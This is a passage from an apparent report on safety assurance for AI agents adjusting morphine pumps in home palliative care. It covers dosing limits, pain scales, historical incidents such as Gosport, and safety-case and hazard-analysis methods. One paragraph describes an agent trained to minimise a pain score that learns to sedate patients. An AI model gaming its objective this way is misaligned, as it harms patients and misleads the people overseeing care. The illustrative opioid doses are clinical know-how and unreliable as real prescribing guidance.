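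People who live far from a specialist may gain most from an agent's routine treatment adjustments, but many of them also live far from an emergency department. If the agent calls for help at 3 a.m., it may arrive too late. A health system could set narrower operating limits for these patients, such as allowing diuretic changes only on days when a nurse could visit. The limits would make the agent less useful to them, but they would probably still get more care than they do now.

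People who can't turn over in bed can develop pressure sores if nobody turns them, and someone who falls while alone may lie on the floor until morning. A robot that brings water, picks up a dropped phone or calls for help could reduce some of these harms without lifting anyone. A robot that lifts people needs much stronger evidence of safety, because it could drop and injure someone who lives alone, with nobody there to help.

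## Palliative care, where death is expected

ARPA-H will judge its heart-failure agents partly by whether fewer patients die of heart disease. That measure is of little use for an agent caring for someone in the last weeks of life. Palliative care aims to improve quality of life for people with life-threatening or incurable illnesses and for their families. It covers physical, psychological, social and spiritual needs and may last for years, according to *Risks to medication delivery using ambulatory infusion pumps*, a report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigators.

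### Why survival is a poor measure of safety

Suppose a hospice looks after 1,000 people who all die within three months. The death rate is 100% whether the care is good or bad, and length of survival is not a much better measure. If overdoses shortened 20 of those lives by five days each, average survival would fall by a tenth of a day, which nobody would notice. An agent that never gave opioids might match the hospice on survival while leaving people in severe pain.

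Individual deaths are also hard to interpret. People dying of cancer usually become drowsy, and their breathing slows or becomes irregular. An opioid overdose can cause the same signs, so an early death from overdose can look like a death from the illness. Families can make the opposite mistake and blame morphine for a death it did not cause.

A safety assessment therefore has to measure pain, breathlessness, agitation, level of consciousness, and whether the care matched the patient's wishes. It needs all of these because a heavily sedated patient will score well on pain and agitation, and while some people want that sedation, others would accept some pain to be able to talk to their children.

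Medical records are an unreliable guide to patients' wishes about their care. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a multi-hospital study in which recorded orders matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. An agent that followed those orders perfectly would often give people care they did not want.

### Judging pain in someone who cannot speak

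Many patients can rate their own pain from 0 to 10 until near the end. After that, carers use scales based on what they can see and hear. The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD) gives up to two points each for breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. The Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale rates agitation and consciousness from +4 (combative) through 0 (alert and calm) to −5 (no response to voice or touch).

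Pain scales of this kind detect distress better than they identify its cause. A grimace can come from pain, fear or a full bladder, and a patient too drowsy to grimace may score low while still in pain. PAINAD also gives two points for a pattern of deep breaths and long pauses that is common near death, whether or not the patient is in pain.

*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* describes how PainChek, a phone and tablet app, automates part of the assessment. The app checks a three-second scan of the face for nine signs of pain, and a carer then answers questions about 33 other signs, such as sounds and movements. Each sign present scores one point. A total of 7 to 11 means mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate, and 16 or more severe.

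*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared the PainChek app with the Abbey Pain Scale, an older observational scale, in 103 American nursing home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two raters assessed each resident, one with each tool, and neither knew the other's result. They agreed in 92.7% of cases with no pain, 69.1% with mild pain, 75% with moderate pain and 83.3% with severe pain. Agreement between the raters doesn't show that either was right about what the resident felt. Two of the paper's five authors worked for the app's maker.

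An agent couldn't rely on PainChek overnight. The face scan supplies at most nine points, so with nobody there to answer the other questions, the result could never be worse than "mild". Nursing homes already use the app widely, and *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 residents. But trained staff carried out those assessments, so they aren't evidence that the app works without a person.

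### One night with a morphine pump

As in the diuretic example, the numbers here are only illustrative.

A woman of 66 has pancreatic cancer that has spread to her liver. She is at home, and her husband is asleep in the next room. A small pump delivers morphine under her skin at 1.25 mg an hour, or 30 mg a day. She has told her doctor that she wants to avoid severe pain, be awake enough to talk in the mornings, and stay out of hospital. Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. an agent may adjust the pump. A sensor under the mattress measures her breathing and movement, and the agent can talk to her. Her doctor has set these operating limits:

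- If she rates her pain at 5 or more, the agent may give an extra 3 mg, at most once an hour and three times a night.
- It may raise the steady rate once a night, by no more than 20%, if two extra doses have helped but the pain has returned.
- The total over the eight hours may not exceed 20 mg.
- It may not give an extra dose or raise the rate if she is confused, hard to wake or taking fewer than ten breaths a minute, or if a sensor has failed.

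Rate increases are limited because morphine, like insulin, can build up, and a new rate takes many hours to reach its full effect. Four hourly increases of 20% would more than double the rate (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07).

| Time | Readings | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 11.00 p.m. | Awake, pain 3, 16 breaths a minute | Changes nothing |
| 12.40 a.m. | Woken by pain, which she rates at 7; 20 breaths | Gives 3 mg and asks again after half an hour |
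| 1.10 a.m. | Pain 3, sleepy but answers clearly, 15 breaths | Changes nothing |
| 3.00 a.m. | Restless, moaning and confused, 18 breaths | Gives no extra dose, calls the palliative care nurse on duty and wakes her husband |
| 4.30 a.m. | Hard to wake, 8 breaths | Pauses the pump and calls the nurse again as an emergency |

Pain is only one possible cause of her restlessness at 3 a.m. She may have a full bladder or an infection, or the morphine itself may be making her agitated. If the agent treated all restlessness as pain, it could give more morphine, make her more restless, and then give still more. The nurse can ask the husband whether her arms are twitching, which can be a sign of too much opioid, and whether she has passed urine.

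At 4.30 the patient may have had too much morphine, or she may be dying of the cancer, and the agent can't tell which from these readings. Pausing the pump gives the nurse some time, because the morphine already in the patient's body wears off over hours. Naloxone, the antidote, could restore her breathing, but a full dose could bring back all her pain at once, so a clinician should decide whether to give it and how much.

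If a patient's doctor and family had already recognised that she was in her last hours, slow breathing would be expected and an emergency call would only distress everyone. The doctor would have to change the alarm rules in advance so that slow breathing didn't trigger a call. The agent shouldn't be able to make this change itself, because it could mistake an overdose for the expected death and turn off the alarm that would bring help.

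If the nurse doesn't answer within ten minutes, the call goes to the doctor on duty and then to the ambulance service, along with the patient's written wishes about going to hospital. If the connection fails, an alarm in the house wakes her husband, and the pump returns to the doctor's original rate, or stays paused if the agent has paused it because her breathing was slow.

Too little morphine is also a hazard. HSSIB investigated the care of Stephen, a 45-year-old man with incurable cancer whose pump became blocked on a hospital ward. The pump sounded its alarm as designed, but staff didn't know that he was no longer receiving his medication. The inquest found that he had probably silenced the alarm at times by pressing buttons. Between four-hourly checks, staff who couldn't hear or see an alarm depended on patients or families to tell them. An agent could help by alerting a nurse's phone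 repeatedly until someone confirmed that the drug was flowing again.

### Proportionate dosing and double effect

The limits in the example follow the principle of proportionate dosing. A clinician gives a dose just large enough to relieve the symptom, checks its effect, and gives more only if the symptom persists. A dose of 30 mg might also have stopped the woman's pain at 12.40, but 3 mg was enough.

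The doctrine of double effect sets out when an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible. It comes from Catholic moral theology, and people usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas. In its common form, it requires that the act not be wrong in itself, that the person intend only the good effect, that the bad effect not be the means to the good one, and that the good be important enough to justify the risk of the bad. A doctor who gives morphine for severe pain, knowing that it might shorten the patient's life, can meet all four conditions. A doctor who gives a fatal dose to end the pain does not, because the patient's death is the means of ending the pain.

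Critics of the doctrine of double effect say that nobody can check a doctor's intentions, and some argue that a foreseen death matters as much as an intended one. Many palliative care specialists also say that carefully adjusted opioids seldom shorten life, so doctors don't need the doctrine to justify most doses.

The condition about means is useful whether or not software can intend anything. Suppose developers train an agent to keep a score for pain and agitation as low as possible. An unconscious patient scores very low, so the agent may learn to achieve comfort by sedating patients. Developers can reduce this risk by measuring wakefulness separately and setting a target for it that reflects the patient's wishes. Reviewers can also check whether each dose followed a recorded symptom and whether a smaller dose had already worked.

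### Syringe drivers with confusable settings

Two failures of human care show what else an agent would need. The first involved syringe drivers, the small pumps that British palliative care has used since the 1980s. Nurses set the speed of two widely used Graseby models in different units, millimetres of syringe travel per hour on the blue one and millimetres per 24 hours on the green one. In an example from GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, a 48 mm syringe meant to last a day needs a setting of 2 on the blue model and 48 on the green. Entering 48 on the blue model would deliver a day's drugs in an hour, while entering 2 on the green one would deliver only a twenty-fourth of the intended dose over the day.

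The British device regulator warned about the confusion in 1994 and 1995, after patients had died, and the manufacturer produced colour-coded labels. The British health department's *Review of the action set out in 'Safer ambulatory syringe drivers'* (DHSC, 2018) reports that the national incident database recorded 175 errors with portable syringe drivers between January 2005 and June 2010, including 53 wrongly set rates. Eight patients died from infusions that ran too fast, though the review doesn't attribute all of these deaths to confusion between the two models. In December 2010 the National Patient Safety Agency told health services to move to safer pumps within five years.

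According to the review, this timing was reasonable, partly because no alternatives existed in the 1990s. But the review also contains evidence of a serious gap in reporting. In June 2010 the regulator wrote that it had received no relevant reports of rate confusion since 2005, because staff had been reporting problems to the safety agency instead. The two bodies then disagreed about whether to act. Reports of harm from an AI agent would need to reach an organisation with the power to restrict or withdraw the agent.

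The labels worked only if a tired nurse noticed them. A stronger safeguard is a pump with its own limit in milligrams, which blocks an excessive dose whatever the agent or nurse enters. In the example, a 20 mg limit would stop the pump from delivering the day's 30 mg in an hour. The pump should also record what it delivered, since a log of the agent's orders would not show a mistake in converting the units.

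### Gosport War Memorial Hospital

At Gosport, a small hospital in the south of England, the pumps delivered the doses staff set. An independent inquiry reported in 2018 that between 1989 and 2000 staff gave opioids without proper clinical reason to 456 patients who died. It estimated that there were probably at least 200 more such patients, whose records were missing. The Gosport Independent Panel's *Chapter 12* concludes that this practice shortened lives.

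Doctors prescribed diamorphine, a strong opioid, before patients needed it. Prescribing in advance can be good end-of-life care because patients don't have to wait for a doctor at night. But the Gosport Independent Panel's *Chapter 2* reports that the usual range was 20 to 200 mg a day, and that nothing specified when nurses should start the drug or increase the dose. Many of the patients had come for rehabilitation or a short stay and were not expected to die. The panel studied the records of 54 such patients in detail and found that 47 had received diamorphine.

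Staff sometimes gave the drugs for agitation, attributed the patient's reduced consciousness to a stroke without evidence, and then continued the drugs or raised the dose. Death certificates further obscured the problem by listing bronchopneumonia, a lung infection common in dying people, as the underlying cause of death for 30% of the patients with evidence of unjustified opioid use, compared with 11% of the others.

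The problem was much easier to see in the overall pattern than in any single death. The hospital had about 100 deaths a year until 1992, just over 200 in 1998, and about 100 again by 2001. The panel found no evidence that sicker patients explained the rise, and concluded that even superficial monitoring of pharmacy data should have raised the alarm. Nurses had raised concerns in 1991, but managers told them to take any further concerns to the doctor whose practice they were questioning. The Independent's *No charges over 101 deaths at scandal-hit hospital, police tell families* reports that in November 2025 police told 101 families there would be no charges over their relatives' deaths, while continuing to send other cases to prosecutors.

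Gosport suggests that an agent's limits should be much narrower than a tenfold dose range. A named clinician should confirm that the patient is receiving palliative care before the agent acts, and each dose increase should require a defined trigger. The record should include the symptom, the dose, its effect and any other cause staff have considered. If a patient becomes unconscious, someone other than the agent should determine why.

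Review should come from outside both the hospital and the company that makes the agent. The reviewers would compare drug use, sedation and deaths with the levels expected for similar patients, and nurses and families could complain to them directly. A fault in an agent used in 5,000 homes could harm many more people than one ward did. But the agent's logs would all have the same format, so outsiders with access to them could find the pattern sooner.

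Some hospice records are still incomplete. Paul and Turley (2023), in *Anticipatory Syringe Driver Prescribing on the Inpatient Unit*, audited 101 admissions to a Birmingham hospice. Doctors had prescribed 28 infusions for use if needed. All had appropriate doses, but only three had a documented reason. Software could block an infusion until someone entered a reason, although busy staff might pick the first option on the list.

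### Predicting death and prompting conversations

No published trial appears to have tested an AI agent that adjusts a dying person's opioids at home. Most research concerns earlier decisions. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review, found nine studies on identifying people who may need palliative care, often by predicting when they will die. Six studies concerned symptoms, including some on systems that use facial expressions, voices or radar, and four concerned supporting conversations about care.

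The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Manz and colleagues in nine clinical practices, summarised in *Cancer Informatics*. A program estimated the risk of death for people with advanced cancer, and the researchers combined its predictions with prompts to clinicians. Clinicians who received the prompts were three times more likely to have early conversations about the goals of care, and less likely to give cancer drugs near the end of life. Because the trial tested predictions and prompts together, it can't show how much the predictions contributed. More conversations also don't guarantee that patients get the care they ask for.

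Predictions of death can be dangerous if staff use them to decide treatment. Suppose a model predicts that a woman will die within a fortnight, so her doctors don't treat her pneumonia. If she dies, the prediction looks accurate even though it helped to cause her death. Staff at Gosport repeatedly judged, without good clinical reason, that patients were close to death. A prediction is a good reason to ask someone about their wishes, but not a good reason to raise their opioid dose.

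Researchers are also testing AI that holds the conversation itself. *PreCare* (2025) describes an assistant designed to help people explore their values and learn about their options. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) studies the idea in an emergency department. Feasibility and acceptability are sensible to study first, but a later trial would have to check whether patients received the care they had said they wanted.

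*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed bias about ethnicity, age and diagnosis in a substantial proportion of its answers to questions on pain management, access to care, planning and where people prefer to die. The researchers wrote the questions to expose bias, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, and newer models may differ. But an agent that underestimated pain in one group of patients could undertreat them every night, so reviewers should compare doses and symptoms between groups.

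### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When patients can no longer decide, a relative or other representative usually has to judge what they would have chosen. Most people leave no written instructions, and those that exist often don't cover the situation, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025). *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found relatives were wrong in roughly a third of their predictions. *I Wish I Knew* adds that earlier conversations between patients and relatives may not make these predictions more accurate, which is a good reason to record patients' wishes in their own words.

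In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using large surveys to build a statistical model that would predict a patient's preferences from characteristics such as age, gender and religion (*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). Critics object that a decision about one person should reflect that person's values, not those of people who resemble them. Earp and colleagues later proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing, such as social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the personalised approach and notes that relatives find these decisions difficult and very stressful.

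*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) disputes the value of such models. People rarely post about feeding tubes or sedation, so the model would have to infer a life-or-death choice from remarks about other things. If someone has written clearly about the choice, their family can read it without a model.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than relatives do. It describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, which looks too strong if they are right about two times in three on yes-or-no choices. It also reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so any prediction, and even a patient's own earlier instructions, may not match what the patient now wants. An agent can reduce this problem by asking patients again while they can still answer. Once they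 cannot, a prediction might help the family think, but the evidence does not support letting it decide.

### Whether a dying person is owed human presence

Many people believe that nobody should have to die with only a machine for company. One argument is that comfort comes partly from knowing that another person has chosen to be there, whereas an agent gives up nothing to talk with a patient at 4 a.m. Another is that sitting with dying people shows respect, because it shows that they still matter when they can no longer do much for anyone else. On this view, leaving them to machines would be neglect even if their pain were perfectly controlled.

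Some people, however, would rather be alone, or find it easier to tell a machine about their fear or incontinence. This suggests that society owes the dying an offer of human company, which they can refuse. Others have no family or friends left, and at night they may have only an agent to talk to. That is a good reason to let them talk to one, but not to stop looking for a volunteer or nurse who could come. The agent should never pretend to be human, since a confused woman might believe it is her daughter.

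Staff shortages can be used to argue for or against using an agent. If an agent watches the pump and writes the notes, a nurse may have an extra hour to sit with someone, but the hospice might equally respond by employing fewer nurses. A trial could measure how long staff spend at the bedside with and without the agent.

In the morphine example, the agent lets the husband sleep, which may matter a lot to him after weeks of broken nights, but he could also sleep through his wife's death. The couple can decide beforehand how early the agent should wake him. The signs of approaching death are uncertain, though, so any rule that is likely to wake him in time will also wake him on nights when she doesn't die.

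## Hazard analysis and the safety case

Before relying on the dose limits and alarms in the morphine example, a hospice would need good reason to believe that they work and that nobody has overlooked a danger. Engineers look for dangers with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

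### From a hazard to an acceptable risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. ISO reviewed the current edition (ISO, 2019) in 2025 and kept it in force. Under the standard, a manufacturer first describes what the device is for and how people could foreseeably misuse it. The morphine agent is for adults receiving palliative care at home. One foreseeable misuse is a worried husband asking for an extra dose while his wife is asleep.

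The manufacturer then works out how each hazard could lead to harm. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) does this for the T34, a syringe driver, with a table that traces each hazard through a sequence of events and a hazardous situation to the harm. For the agent, one such chain starts with the morphine. The woman's kidneys begin to fail, so the drug builds up in her body. Her breathing slows while the pump keeps running, and eventually she stops breathing. Under ISO 14971, the morphine would be the hazard and the running pump the hazardous situation, although people often call both hazards.

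In the standard, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A common way to estimate the likelihood is to multiply the probability of the hazardous situation by the probability that it causes harm. Suppose that, for each patient, the pump keeps running after breathing has slowed on one night in 2,000, and one such episode in 20 ends in death or serious injury. The probability of death or serious injury is then one in 40,000 per patient per night. A service with 500 patients would expect one such harm about every 80 nights.

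ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer's senior managers to define a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, based on regulations and relevant standards, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The standard sets no numerical limit. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to design it out, then add protection such as an alarm, and use warnings and training only for the risk that remains. A syringe that holds just one night's morphine is a design measure. An automatic stop is a protective measure, but it creates a risk of untreated pain.

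The manufacturer finally weighs the overall remaining risk against the benefit and documents the result before selling the device. The process continues after the sale because ISO applies it to every phase of a device's life and expects manufacturers to monitor whether their controls work.

A hazard that nobody thinks of never enters this process. One method for finding hazards, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), takes each action a controller can perform and considers four ways it could cause harm. For the morphine agent, these could be:

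- It fails to act, and the pump keeps running after breathing has slowed.
- It acts when it shouldn't, and treats restlessness from a full bladder with morphine.
- It acts at the wrong time, and gives a second dose before the first has taken full effect.
- It continues an action for too long, and leaves the pump paused after breathing has recovered, so the pain returns.

Researchers are also trying to automate hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes a list of 11 possible losses that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced for a patient-controlled infusion pump. The list covers delivery of too much or too little medication, needle injuries, lawsuits and damage to the manufacturer's reputation, but omits uncontrolled pain, the usual reason for having such a pump. A model may help analysts catch hazards they have forgotten, but a palliative care nurse would probably have noticed this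 omission at once.

### Standards for software and for its users

Another standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. It divides software into three classes by the worst harm a failure could contribute to: none (A), a non-serious injury (B), or a serious injury or death (C). When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a programming fault. Software that controls an opioid pump would normally be in class C, so its manufacturer would have to document the requirements and detailed design, test the parts separately and together, control every version, and investigate problems after release.

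IEC 62304 has extra rules for software that comes from elsewhere without adequate development records. A language model licensed from another company would probably fall under them. The manufacturer must specify what it needs the outside software to do and check the supplier's list of known faults. Such a list is less useful for a language model, whose errors can depend on how a patient phrases an answer. The standard covers how software is developed, so following it makes programming faults less likely but can't show that 3 mg of morphine is the right dose for a particular patient.

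England has two further standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who is an experienced clinician. A medical device that goes into a health IT system must meet DCB0129 as well as ISO 14971, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. The service advises adopters to check that the developer has complied with DCB0129 and then assess the risks of their own deployment. The manufacturer can't assess those risks for them because it doesn't know, for example, that a hospice has one nurse covering 40 homes at night.

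The service describes compliance as a legal requirement, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the standards for now. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both care organisations and IT suppliers.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted clinical risk management to be mandatory, and they consistently judged the current means of enforcing it insufficient. NHS England's page on *Clinical Risk Management* gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for comments on the standards. A hospice that adopted an agent at the end of 2026 would therefore probably have had to write a safety case under rules that predate such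 agents.

### SAM: an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care

A British project examined how these methods would apply to an infusion pump that uses AI to adjust treatment. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes intravenous medication as complex, with frequent errors that automation might reduce. The researchers asked what assurance patients, staff and regulators need, and whether existing methods could provide it.

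Researchers mapped how intensive care staff give infusions in practice, including variations that a written procedure leaves out. They also interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, technology developers and regulators, and published the results in 2022. Interviewees raised the safety of the infusion pump and its possible effect on the relationship between patients and clinicians, which technical standards hardly cover. The researchers recommended assessing the whole system of care, including the people in it, and found that developers needed to know more about existing standards.

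Many of the hazards concerned how people would work with the pump. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* turns them into requirements:

- Staff might rely too much on the AI or lose the skills to take over, so they need training in its limitations and continued practice of core clinical skills.
- Clinicians feel responsible for their patients, so they must be able to override the pump.
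- They need alerts that tell them what the pump is doing, but too many alerts would make them stop paying attention.
- The hospital should introduce the system gradually, starting in low-risk areas.

Interviews and simulations are good ways to find such requirements, but they can't show how often a pump would harm someone. Some of the requirements are too vague to test. For example, "awareness of what the AI is doing" could become a rule that a nurse taking over at 3 a.m. must be able to state the current rate and the last three doses within a minute, which a hospital could test on an ordinary night. The last requirement is a reason not to start with a morphine agent in patients' homes, because neither the drug nor the setting is low-risk.

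### Claims about data and models

A reviewer can read the rules that ordinary software follows, but a trained model's behaviour depends on its data. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York developed a method for this problem called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). In Silicon Republic's *How scientists are trying to make autonomous tech safer*, Hawkins described the existing approach to safety in autonomous technology as "haphazard". The article reported that developers had already used AMLAS in healthcare and transport.

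AMLAS starts from what the whole system must do. If the pump has to pause within two minutes of breathing becoming dangerously slow, the model that counts breaths from the mattress sensor might need to be accurate to within two breaths a minute. The safety case then needs claims about four properties of the data:

- *Relevance.* The recordings come from the same type of sensor in real homes.
- *Completeness.* They include very heavy patients, irregular breathing near death, and beds with two people in them.
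- *Accuracy.* A reliable monitor supplied the true breathing rate.
- *Balance.* There are enough recordings of slow breathing.

Without the last property, a good score can be meaningless. If slow breathing makes up 1% of the recordings, a model could get all of those wrong and still be right 99% of the time.

Further claims concern how the developers trained the model, how it performed on data they had kept separate, and whether it still works once connected to the real sensor and pump. AMLAS covers only the trained component, while York's later method, SACE, covers a complete autonomous system in its surroundings, including what happens when it leaves its operating limits. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which funded the work, calls SACE the first detailed process for making a safety case for such systems in *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*.

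These claims are much harder to support for a large language model, because a company that licenses one usually can't inspect the training data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 112 studies, explains other ways these models differ from the machines that safety cases were designed for. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and its behaviour varies with its instructions and the tools it can use. The supplier may also update the model without the user's control, so that the evidence applies to a version no longer in use.

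One proposal is to link each claim to live measurements. Suppose the morphine safety case includes a claim that a nurse answers 99% of the agent's calls within ten minutes. If the figure drops to 95%, the claim is no longer true, and the hospice should suspend the agent's authority to change doses until it has fixed the problem. The hospice should also suspend that authority when the language model is replaced with a new version, until someone has repeated the relevant tests.

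Lee, Zhu and colleagues also describe comparative arguments, which claim that a system is no riskier than what people use now. These suit care where nobody can define a perfect decision, but their value depends on how good current care is. HSSIB found that a blocked pump on a hospital ward could go unnoticed between four-hourly checks, so an agent could match that standard and still perform poorly. The worked example that Lee, Zhu and colleagues give is a system that helps a government assess tenders, and their approach still needs testing in patient care.

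Manufacturers also have to keep the case consistent with different versions of a product. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) builds part of a case for a family of infusion pumps with optional features, such as a check on the delivery rate. The same argument can cover pumps with different alarms, provided the developers have shown that their model of the pumps is accurate.

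### A safety case for the overnight morphine pump

The FDA's guidance on infusion pumps, which *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) quotes, recommends a separate safety case for each newly developed pump. It should cover the intended users and the conditions of use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence systems, offers a general form for the top claim: within its defined scope, the system achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. For the morphine pump, the top claim might be:

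*Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the agent can adjust morphine within the doctor's limits, for adults receiving palliative care at home, with no more risk of overdose or severe pain than a fixed-rate pump and a nurse on call.*

Five sub-claims would have to support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. The analysis has found the important hazards | Reports of past pump incidents; reviews by nurses, patients and families; a second analysis by an outside team |
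| 2. The pump never exceeds the doctor's limits, whatever the agent orders | Bench tests with wrong and hostile orders; measurements of the volume delivered |
| 3. The system detects dangerously slow breathing within two minutes | Comparison with a reference monitor in people taking opioids at home, including some who are close to death |
| 4. The agent correctly judges pain, confusion and drowsiness | Comparison with specialist nurses at the bedside, over many nights in shadow mode |
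| 5. Someone who can treat an overdose arrives in time | Timed, unannounced night-time drills, including in the most distant homes |

The argument is that the team has found the important hazards (1), that the agent doses sensibly (4) within limits it can't exceed (2), and that if a patient still gets too much morphine, the system detects it (3) and a person can help (5). Setting the argument out like this makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer might point out, for example, that none of the sub-claims covers a pump that delivers too little because its line is blocked.

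The fourth sub-claim has no adequate support, because there seems to be no published trial of such an agent. Benchmarks based on medical records can't show whether a model can tell that a tired, frightened woman has become confused, and PainChek needs a carer. Even the shadow-mode study would be difficult, because a nurse at the bedside may wake or comfort the patient and change what the agent is supposed to judge.

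The hospice could wait for better evidence, or it could narrow the agent's operating limits until the safety case no longer depends on that sub-claim. For example, the agent might be allowed to pause the pump but not to give extra doses, which the patient would request by pressing a button. A patient too drowsy to press it would then get no more than the steady rate. This would be easier to defend but less useful, because a patient in pain who was too confused to press the button would have to wait for the nurse.

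### One hazard and four barriers

The most serious hazard in the example is an infusion that continues after the woman's breathing has slowed. Four barriers are meant to prevent that hazard from causing her death.

*Detection.* The mattress sensor counts her breaths. It could fail if her husband lay down beside her and it picked up his breathing instead.

*Limit.* The pump can deliver at most 20 mg over the eight hours, even if nobody notices a problem. But if her kidneys are failing, 20 mg may be too much. The limit also depends on someone entering the right concentration, because the pump measures volume and uses the entered concentration to calculate the dose. If the syringe contains morphine at twice that concentration, she could receive 40 mg while the record shows 20 mg.

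*Stop.* The agent pauses the pump when her breathing slows, but a late pause may not save her.

*Human response.* The agent calls for help, which works only if someone who can treat her arrives in time.

Three of the four barriers depend on the mattress sensor, so one sensor error can disable all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the sensor counts the husband's breaths instead of the patient's, the system detects nothing, and the agent neither pauses the pump nor calls anyone.

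Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensor misses 2% of episodes of slow breathing. When it detects one, the pump fails to stop 0.1% of the time, and help comes too late 20% of the time. The automatic stop then fails in about 2.1% of all episodes and the human response in about 21.6%. An engineer who treated these failures as independent would multiply the two rates and expect both to fail in about 0.45% of episodes, or one in 220. The correct figure is about 2%, or one in 50, because both barriers fail whenever the sensor misses an episode.

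A second sensor of a different kind, such as a finger probe with its own battery and a direct connection to the pump, would help more than another alarm on the same mattress. If it missed 10% of episodes, for reasons unrelated to the mattress sensor's misses, the two together would miss only 0.2%. But both may miss an episode for the same reason. For example, she might take off the probe and leave the bed to use the toilet, then fall asleep in a chair, where neither sensor can measure her.

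Other shared causes are easy to overlook. If the agent runs on a remote server, a lost internet connection can prevent both the stop and the call, so the pump needs to be able to stop by itself. The wrong concentration makes the limit ineffective and also misleads the nurse, who may look for another cause of the slow breathing because the recorded dose seems safe.

### When paper replaces safety

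The main criticism of safety cases is that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, made this objection in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead try to show how a system could be dangerous. A manufacturer has an even stronger reason to look for that evidence, because it can't sell the product without a convincing case.

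In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people responsible had largely treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must already be safe. They had also left many hazards unresolved.

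Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers should challenge them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each AI safety case before approval, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that auditors can trace changes. But appointing an independent reviewer is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and the inquiry found that the adviser failed to do the job properly. An outside reviewer of the morphine agent would need the raw test data, the right to run new tests, and payment that doesn't depend on approval.

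The other reply is to put the counter-evidence into the safety case. Next to each claim, the authors list what could make it false, which safety engineers call defeaters. For the breathing sensor, the list would include a second person in the bed, an empty bed and the irregular breathing of someone close to death. Each defeater stays open until a test rules it out or a named person with the authority to accept the risk does so. This makes it harder to hide a weakness, but it doesn't help with weaknesses nobody has thought of, and authors can still leave out defeaters they don't know how to answer.

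Language models could worsen the problem of paper safety, because they can produce a long, plausible document in minutes. They could also help reviewers find missing sections or contradictions. But if similar models write and check the hazard analysis, they may miss the same hazards, which is another common-cause failure. Someone also has to test the sensor by lying on the mattress, because neither model can detect that it counts the husband's breaths.

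## How much evidence would show that a system is safe

Suppose the hospice runs the morphine agent for 250 nights and no patient comes to serious harm. An agent that caused serious harm on one night in 100 would still have about an 8% chance of producing the same record (0.99^250 ≈ 0.08).

### Counting cases without a failure

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

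p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is above 30

This is the 95% upper limit. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run of n successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8, the number of pig organs SRT-H operated on | 31% |
| 250, the threshold in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

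*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

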